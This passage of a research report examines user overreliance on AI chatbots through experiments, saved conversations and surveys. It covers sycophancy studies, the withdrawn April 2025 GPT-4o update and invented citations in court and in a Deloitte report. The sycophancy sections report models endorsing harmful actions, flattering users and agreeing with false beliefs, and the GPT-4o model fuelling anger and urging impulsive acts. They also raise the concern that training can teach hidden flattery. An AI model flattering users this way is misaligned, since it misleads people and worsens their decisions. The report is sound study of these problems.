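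These experiments can show that people fail to notice errors, but not how often ordinary users are misled, which also depends on how often the system is wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the question about the car a character drives but were often right on the other five. If a model had answered five of the six correctly, people who copied it would have raised their accuracy from 27.5% to 83%, and hardly any of them would have needed to say "I don't know".

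The film experiments also don't show that participants were foolish. They didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would get wrong, and their past experience with chatbots may have been good. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people say "I don't know" just as rarely when the advice is usually right. People might then say it even less often, and they would have better reason to.

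The experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which the adviser was right four times and then wrong, is probably the closest of these to everyday use of a mostly accurate model. A system that makes few errors can still cause a high rate of overreliance. If a chatbot gives 5 wrong answers in 100 and its users accept 4 of them, overreliance is 80%, although only 4% of all its answers mislead anyone. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those 4 answers are about.

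### How much people learn from feedback

In the third experiment of Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), 450 people solved reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant that was right on some and wrong on others. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out immediately whether they had been correct. Because the assistant gave both right and wrong advice, the experiment can test whether feedback helps people tell the two apart or only makes them warier. The figures below cover puzzles on which people chose to consult the assistant.

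| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 88% | 92% |
| Wrong advice followed | 80% | 58% |
| Discrimination | 8 points | 35 points |

People who got pay and feedback rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. They still followed more than half of the wrong advice, and the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of pay. People who doubted the advice could work out the answer themselves, as with the logic puzzles in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment.

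Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how far each piece of feedback changes what people believe. They had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, and told them after every answer whether the AI had been right. The researchers compared participants' beliefs with a standard formula for learning from evidence. Suppose someone thinks that a system is right with probability $p$, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from $S$ earlier answers. After $c$ right answers and $f$ wrong ones, the belief should become

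$$\frac{Sp + c}{S + c + f}.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $S = 10$, one wrong answer should lower the belief from 80% to 73%. On average, participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which would leave them at 76% in this example.

That average combines two very different responses. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that participants didn't change their stated belief 67% of the time. When they did, they changed it by nearly the amount the formula gives. Some participants who didn't change it may have learned nothing from the feedback, while others may have thought a change of a few points wasn't worth reporting.

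### Who doubts, who checks and who relies anyway

Feedback can also come from users who check an answer themselves, but they first need a reason to doubt it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies offer the public. They distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance. A customer might doubt what an airline's chatbot says about refunds but act on it anyway, or look for the rule and not find it.

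All 18 listed studies examined reliance, six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. None examined all three. Researchers therefore can't yet say what share of users become suspicious of an invented fact, how many of those check it, or how many rely on it regardless. Field studies of organisations' own chatbots are rare, so most of the evidence comes from simulated advice, search tasks and quizzes. No study compared topics to see whether people take more care over, say, medical answers than shopping advice.

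Liu and colleagues found some differences between people who relied too much on a language model and those who relied on it less. They recorded 77 people solving quizzes, summarising articles and planning trips with a model whose answers contained planted errors. Those who relied on it too much often read the task carelessly, copied whole paragraphs and kept going back to the model. Some hesitated over false information and then accepted it. People who relied on it less read the task carefully and looked closely at the details.

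An organisation's name may also make checking seem unnecessary, although there is little research on this. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. The correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

### Uses that give no feedback

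Trust based on experience becomes justified when people find out how often a system is right, but in many uses they never do. Jones and colleagues note that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes errors hard for them to spot. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take months or years to appear. A failed job application has many possible causes besides a bad cover letter, and some questions about history or relationships never get a definite answer.

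Even prompt feedback takes a while to reveal a fairly accurate system's errors. If a system is wrong with probability $e$ and a user learns the truth about $n$ of its answers, the chance of seeing at least one error is

$$1-(1-e)^n,$$

assuming that the errors are independent. For a system that is wrong 20% of the time, a user needs to learn the truth about 14 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. For one that is wrong 5% of the time, it takes 59. If the user learns the truth about only one answer in ten, it takes about 600 questions.

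Feedback on one kind of question can also raise trust on another. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, although its accuracy differed between tasks. Someone who has seen a chatbot's spreadsheet formulas work every day for a year has good reason to trust its formulas. Some of that trust may carry over to its advice on heart supplements, where the user may never find out that it was wrong.

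## When people prefer the system that serves them worse

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend may never find out whether its advice was good. A reply that takes their side is pleasant to read but may leave out the friend's point of view. Researchers have tested whether people prefer such replies even when they end up worse off, and OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is an example from real use.

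### How often chatbots take the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user in ways that make its answers less accurate or its advice worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a broad form of sycophancy, in which a model endorses the user's actions, views or self-image. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts the user but still flatters them.

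The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, three kinds of message. For each, they calculated how often the model endorsed the user's action, leaving out replies that took no clear position.

- On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more.
- On 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes, the models endorsed the action 51% of the time. The researchers had chosen only posts whose authors the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was 0%.
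- On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as the models affirming users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure is probably in percentage points, because 48, 51 and 47 average about 49, and the 51 is an increase from zero, which can't be expressed as a relative percentage. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in ordinary requests for advice.

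### Worse judgement and higher ratings

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes. The community had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic model or a more critical one.

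Afterwards, participants rated how right they thought they were, how willing they were to repair the relationship, and what they thought of the adviser. The table shows how many points higher or lower each rating was after sycophantic replies, on a seven-point scale. All the differences are statistically significant.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
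|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | -1.34 | -1.04 | -0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. They were also about 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

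In the live chats, users rated the sycophantic model's quality 0.46 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A company that relied on ratings would pick this model and not find out that its users apologized less.

The evidence that the sycophantic advice was worse is stronger for the imagined disputes than for the real ones, because many outsiders had agreed that the person in the imagined dispute was in the wrong. For the real conflicts, the researchers had only the participant's account, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The differences in the table could come from flattery making people more sure of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. The ratings record what people intended to do just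 after reading the advice, which may differ from what they did later.

Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may be why they made people less willing to apologise. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. The researchers didn't control who saw it that way, so some people may have called the adviser objective because it had convinced them.

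### A friendly tone and an AI label

People who like a reply that takes their side might simply like its friendly tone. To separate the two, Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in the first experiment in a warm, informal style and others in a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Making a sycophantic chatbot sound less friendly would therefore probably not remove the harm.

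In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. This made no significant difference to participants' judgements of the dispute either, but those who thought a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher and the adviser's integrity 1.09 points higher. An AI label may therefore lower users' trust in a chatbot without making them any more careful about its advice.

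Neither result rules out a small effect of tone or labels, because the main estimates in these experiments have margins of error of about a third of a point. But an effect as large as that of sycophancy would almost certainly have shown up.

### The objection that people flatter each other too

In July 2026, *Science* published a letter about the study from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, with a reply from the researchers. Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepts that the experiments show a causal link between how developers train models and how people behave afterwards, but raises questions about method. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's main question, whether popular online comments and expert answers represent how people talk to each other. People also flatter each other, and a friend who hears about a quarrel may respond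 much more gently than a stranger on Reddit.

Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI system to play. They had used judgements from outsiders with no stake in the dispute because many people regard AI as a neutral source, and judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. They said it is an open question whether a comparison with close friends would make the gap larger or smaller.

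Meng's objection applies to the claim that AI is more sycophantic than people. It is a much weaker objection to the three experiments, which compared people who received sycophantic replies with people who received critical ones. If friends are as sycophantic as chatbots, their flattery may do similar harm.

Meng also argues that seeming empathetic and usable encourages people to adopt AI systems, and that reducing sycophancy could make the systems seem less so. The higher ratings in the experiments suggest that this drawback is real. A developer that made its chatbot more critical might lose users to a competitor that didn't.

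### Training models to be warm

Cheng and colleagues changed the tone of a reply but kept its advice the same. Training a model to sound warmer may also change what it says. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o and four smaller models.

For the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style. They instructed it to keep every fact while validating the user's feelings and writing as if to a trusted friend. They then trained each model they tested to imitate the rewritten replies and compared it with the original model on questions with known answers.

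| Subject | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

Across these tests, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract must describe particular models or conditions, since the averages are lower.

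The warm models did worse when the user seemed to need support. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, and narrowed to 5.2 points when they expressed admiration for the model. When users stated a wrong belief, the gap was 11 points. In one example, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

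To test whether warmth was responsible, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer, so further training alone doesn't explain the result. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it to be, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

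Developers would have seen little sign of this problem in standard tests. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on a test of general knowledge.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models were less accurate, but they didn't test whether users preferred them, so their study alone doesn't show that people prefer a worse system. They also tested older models with a fairly simple training method. They suggest trying to reward accuracy and warmth together, which might let a company avoid much of the loss in accuracy.

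### Warm wording and wrong answers

Yazan and colleagues studied users instead, and changed the chatbot's tone while keeping its answers the same. They had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. The neutral version stated its answer and linked to sources. The warm version gave the same answer with emojis and emotional language, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to keep chatting. Participants could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

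The odds that a participant agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. Someone who would accept a wrong answer from the neutral version half the time would accept it from the warm version about 67% of the time. This result from 199 people is statistically significant (p = .030), but it is only modest evidence.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a significant effect only on wrong answers. But the odds of accepting right answers rose almost as much, by a factor of about 1.9, an increase that narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Warmth may therefore have made people readier to accept any answer without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This would also explain why the warm chatbot didn't significantly change participants' overall accuracy, since half of its answers were right.

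Warmth had no significant effect on checking either, although people who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to look elsewhere.

If warmth makes people accept more of a system's answers, right or wrong, it can help users of an accurate system and harm users of an inaccurate one. The danger is greater if training for warmth also makes the system less accurate, because users would then get more wrong answers and accept a larger share of them. Neither study tested the two effects together.

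Yazan and colleagues also describe two earlier studies that compared people's opinions of a system with how well it served them. Takayanagi and colleagues found that people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse. Liang and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with Bing Chat than with ordinary Bing search on all 24 search tasks in their study. People felt more successful with the chatbot but did no better. Their satisfaction was partly reasonable, since the chatbot saved them time and clicks.

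### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a similar conflict between approval and quality when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier chats and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

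Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model in three ways:

- In offline evaluations, the model responded to prepared sets of messages. The results generally looked good, but none of these tests tracked sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model. OpenAI looked at their ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used the model, and they seemed to like it.
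- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly report sycophancy.

OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough reason to withhold an update that did well on the other measures. It launched the update and later called that decision wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

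In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help if users come to regret bad advice, but it would help less with the users in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, who might go on believing that they had been right and the chatbot had been helpful.

In the longer account, OpenAI made promises that rely less on users' opinions. It said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and give more weight to what its expert testers noticed. It would treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised an optional early testing phase and notes on the known limitations of even small updates.

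Even as a single example, the case is good evidence that a model can do well in offline tests and please the users who try it, yet be bad enough for its maker to withdraw it within days.

It is much weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal was to blame, because OpenAI made several changes at once and its account doesn't compare versions with and without the new signal. The company says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* is more definite, describing a system that had learned to ask, "Does this immediately please the customer?" This explanation is plausible and fits the theory that training on approval rewards whatever raters like.

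The case cannot show that user feedback is useless, either. OpenAI was watching feedback, among other signals, after the launch when it decided that something was wrong. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and they may have exposed a problem that the small test had missed. OpenAI also gave no figures for how much the test users liked the model or how many people its advice harmed.

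A single failure also can't show how often this happens. The flattery in this update was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch over a weekend. A model that was only slightly too agreeable might pass the same tests and stay in use for months.

### How OpenAI has measured sycophancy since

OpenAI began to train directly against sycophancy with GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a prepared set of conversations, where a lower score is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common in the main GPT-5 model than in GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

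The results from real conversations are more convincing because they show that the improvement went beyond the prepared test. But both sets of results depend on how well OpenAI's scoring recognises flattery. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, argues that penalising flattery could teach a model to flatter in ways that people don't notice. It still calls the change a large improvement in the short run, since GPT-4o's flattery had been so blatant.

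OpenAI also began testing for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, a related but separate problem, in October 2025 with its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for ChatGPT's new default models in August 2026, includes tests in which a simulated user tries to draw out bad replies over a long conversation. On emotional reliance, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 98.9% for the previous default model. The card has no separate section on sycophancy, although OpenAI may still measure it internally.

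The only statistically significant decline in these simulated conversations was on self-harm, where the share of replies that complied fell from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users, so it released the model and said it would investigate the difference. Once again it launched despite a warning sign because online results looked good, but this time those results included how often the model behaved badly, which is much better evidence than whether users liked it. Still, a short trial may contain few of the rare, difficult conversations that the simulations were designed to test.

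Reports from late 2026 suggest that sycophancy remains a problem. In October, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users who are wrong. Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes Stanford University research on how language models' known weaknesses have changed over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. Three weaknesses had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

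## What real use and surveys show

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew did well in a small trial but badly within days of its full release. Experiments could mislead in a similar way, because researchers choose the questions, pay the participants and often decide in advance when the system will be wrong. They can check their results against saved conversations, measurements of people's work, reports of individual failures and surveys, though each is incomplete. A transcript doesn't show what the user believed, and a survey records only what people say they believe, not what they did.

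### How often users question a chatbot

Biswas and Lin examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs came from two collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared publicly, and the researchers used English ones with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to contribute. Both collections end in 2025, so many of the answers came from older models.

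In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users questioned 28.7% of these answers. Some asked something like "What is your source?", and others called the answer wrong or offered a correction. In the remaining pairs, users carried on without a visible objection.

A language model sorted the replies into these groups. One person reviewed samples of the replies it had labelled as checks and challenges, and agreed with 89% of the check labels and 92% of the challenge labels. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed, so the true share could be higher or lower than 28.7%.

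Users questioned answers far more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five of these exchanges, users questioned at least 71% of answers. Conversations this sceptical made up 14.0% of those that opened with a technical problem and 5.2% of those that opened with a writing task. This difference may be partly because a user whose program crashes knows at once that something is wrong.

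Users who had just questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. Most of this link disappeared when the researchers compared exchanges within the same conversation, so it seems to come mostly from differences in how much questioning particular users or tasks involve, rather than from one bad answer making people wary of later ones. Similarly, some participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment always checked, while others never did.

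The wording of an answer only weakly predicted what the user did next. After an answer that contained a hedge, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 1.10 times as high as after other answers, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 1.04 times as high. If 10 users normally check an answer for every 100 who accept it, about 11 would check a hedged one. Partial refusals were much more strongly linked to both responses, with ratios 1.83 times as high for checks and 2.09 times as high for challenges. These figures account for differences in topic, length and model, but they are still correlations, because a chatbot may hedge most on questions that users already find doubtful.

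Users who wanted evidence often had little to inspect. Answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of cases, but only 1.33% contained a web address. In a small check, the word patterns Biswas and Lin used to detect such appeals were right about two thirds of the time, which would put the true share nearer 21%. The saved records may also have lost some links that users saw. Still, many users could only search for the evidence themselves or ask for it from the same chatbot that had made the claim.

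Users who carried on may not have believed the answer. Some may have checked it elsewhere, since the records don't include clicks or searches, and others may have dismissed it and asked about something else. The data also exclude any answer after which the user left, because there was no next message, whether the user was satisfied or gave up in disgust.

The researchers also didn't determine which answers were right. Accepting 71% of them is sensible if most are correct, so this study can't measure the rate of overreliance.

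### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Transcripts seldom show whether AI improved the user's work. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured this for programmers in a randomised trial in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). In the trial, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They chose the tasks themselves and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with two of Anthropic's Claude models.

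| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken developers 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but after the study they thought it had taken about 80. Their overall impression conflicted with the times they had reported for each task. One possible reason is that although developers can quickly find out whether code works by running it, this doesn't show them whether AI saved time. They do each task only once, with or without AI, so they never see how long it would have taken the other way.

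Random assignment makes this good evidence that AI slowed these developers down, though the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. It is weaker evidence about other programmers. These 16 knew their projects extremely well, and the projects had high standards for new code, so AI could help them less than it might help a beginner. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same developers on the same kind of work.

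METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and newer tools. METR (2026) reported the results in February. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

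The true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as an estimate of AI's effect on programmers.

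People may still overestimate the gain. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that a research project hardly needs.

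METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of work instead of people's impressions. A language model read 5,305 sessions in which seven METR staff had used Claude Code, a programming agent, and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. The analysis treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true productivity gain.

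Given this evidence, programmers probably now gain from AI, and many probably misjudge how much. But the 2025 trial of 16 developers is the only study METR knows of that directly compared what people believed with what researchers measured, for the same people and the same quantity.

### Invented citations in court and in a consultancy report

Developers are usually the first to see that their code doesn't work, but a lawyer who files an invented citation may learn about it from the judge, as the attorneys in *Mata v. Avianca* did. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin held more than 500 court decisions that deal with material invented by AI.

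Consultants have made the same mistake. Deloitte agreed to write a report on the Australian government's welfare compliance system for about A$440,000, and the government published it in 2025. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a nonexistent book by one of his colleagues. Other references and a quotation from a court judgment were also false. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o system and repaid part of the fee.

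These cases are good evidence that expertise, high stakes and an easy way to check don't guarantee that anyone will check. Looking up a court decision takes a few minutes, and a lawyer who fails to do so risks a public penalty. The cases can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many documents people prepared with AI or how many errors went unnoticed. If $n$ is the number of recorded cases, $N$ the number of filings prepared with AI, and $d$ the share of bad filings that someone catches and records, the share of filings with invented material is

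$$\frac{n}{N\,d}.$$

The 500 cases recorded in the database are equally consistent with very different rates of bad filings. If lawyers had used AI for 100,000 filings and courts had caught half of the bad ones, 1% of those filings would be bad. With five million filings and the same catch rate, the share would be 0.02%. With 100,000 filings and only one in ten bad ones caught, it would be 5%. The filing totals and catch rates here are invented.

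A rising count is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that more lawyers use AI, that judges have become more alert, or that Charlotin hears about more cases. The count could rise even if each filing became less likely to contain an invented reference, since the newest models hardly ever invent them, according to the Stanford research that Gubailovsky describes. The database also leaves out lawyers who caught an invented case before filing.

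Courts probably catch a larger share of these errors than most readers do, because the opposing side has a strong reason to check citations. Few readers of a consultancy report have such a reason, and Deloitte's errors were discovered because one reader happened to know a colleague's work.

### What people say about trust and what they do

Surveys of representative samples can estimate how common a belief or habit is, as long as people report it accurately. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* reports an October 2025 survey of 5,111 US adults, in which 22% said they got health information from AI chatbots at least sometimes. Among those users, 48% called the information highly convenient but only 18% called it highly accurate, while 23% said it was not too accurate or not accurate at all. Among people who got information from health care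 providers, 65% rated it highly accurate.

Convenience may therefore attract people to chatbots more than accuracy does. However, 45% of people who often turned to chatbots for health information called that information highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who did so less often. Good experiences may have raised frequent users' trust, or people who already trusted chatbots may have used them more, but neither explanation shows that the information was accurate.

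In June 2026, Pew asked another 3,488 adults about using chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% used them for at least one of eight reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor, the decision facing the man with the mole. Among users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and 48% found it somewhat helpful. The earlier 22% came from different questions, so the 34% doesn't show a rise.

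*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of people in the same June survey were uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment. This doesn't conflict with the finding that a quarter diagnose symptoms with a chatbot, since the two groups could be entirely different people. Kikuchi and colleagues give better evidence that some worried people use chatbots anyway. They found that 21% of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who were more excited.

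People may use a system they have doubts about because the alternative takes too much time or money. In the June survey, 22% of adults said they used chatbots for health because the chatbots were cheap or free. PBS describes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether an ailment justifies time off for an appointment. Chatbots don't seem to replace doctors for most people. In a February 2026 poll that PBS cites, about eight in ten adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, and about three in ten had sought it from AI tools.

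International data show more clearly that some people use AI without being willing to trust it. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. In the survey, 66% used AI with some regularity and 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% must have used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

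The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) covers a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in which 49% used chatbots and 59% distrusted companies on AI. By a similar calculation, at least 8% did both. Some of them may think a chatbot is accurate but its maker is careless or greedy. "Trust" in a survey can refer to accuracy, privacy, the company or the effect of AI on society, and respondents may interpret it differently.

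Averages across countries also hide large differences. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes a more recent Gallup survey of 37 countries. The survey found more optimism than concern about AI overall, but high levels of worry in Western countries. Trust and use also varied widely between countries.

Surveys suggest that most people who doubt AI don't regularly check what it tells them, even though checking could protect them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites the Melbourne study's finding that 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. (This is separate from the 66% of people who used AI regularly.) More than half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. The paper also cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly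 checked AI-generated content.

Checking is rare for news too. The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its annual digital news report, and The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports the chatbot results.

| | Use | Stated trust | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general, 47 countries | 66% use it regularly | 46% are willing to trust it | 66% of employees rely on output without checking |
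| Chatbots for news, 48 markets | 10% use them weekly | 44% of users trust the news they provide | 4% regularly click through to sources |
| Chatbots for health, US, October 2025 | 22% use them at least sometimes | 18% of users call the information highly accurate | no figure |

If the 44% and the 4% refer to the same users, about half of the people who get news from chatbots neither say they trust it nor regularly open the sources. Relying on chatbots this way can be reasonable for a sports result, but it is harder to defend for news that affects how people vote or invest. These figures don't distinguish between the two kinds of news.

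Ryser and colleagues surveyed 187 users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about how AI's invented facts had affected them. 68% had come across such errors themselves. 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% said it had dropped a little and 31% said it had dropped a lot. Some of the 31% seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of an invented answer.

About one in nine said they adjusted their trust to the stakes. "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," one wrote. The researchers recruited people through their university, LinkedIn and email, so these percentages may not apply to users in general. The answers alone are also not enough to judge an unchanged level of trust, since some people had been sceptical from the start.

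### Comparison with the experiments

Field evidence and experiments both show that people rely on systems they have doubts about. Jones and colleagues paired students with an adviser that was always wrong. Most of the students followed its advice, then said they would be unlikely to do so in real life. Much larger surveys find similarly mixed attitudes. A company or regulator that asks only about trust could therefore badly underestimate how much people depend on a system.

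Few users in the Pew survey called chatbot health information highly accurate, but people in some experiments followed most of the wrong advice they received. Both findings can be true because Pew asked for a general opinion, while the experimenters watched people respond to a particular answer, often on a subject they knew little about. Someone can believe that chatbots make many mistakes and still see nothing wrong with the answer on the screen.

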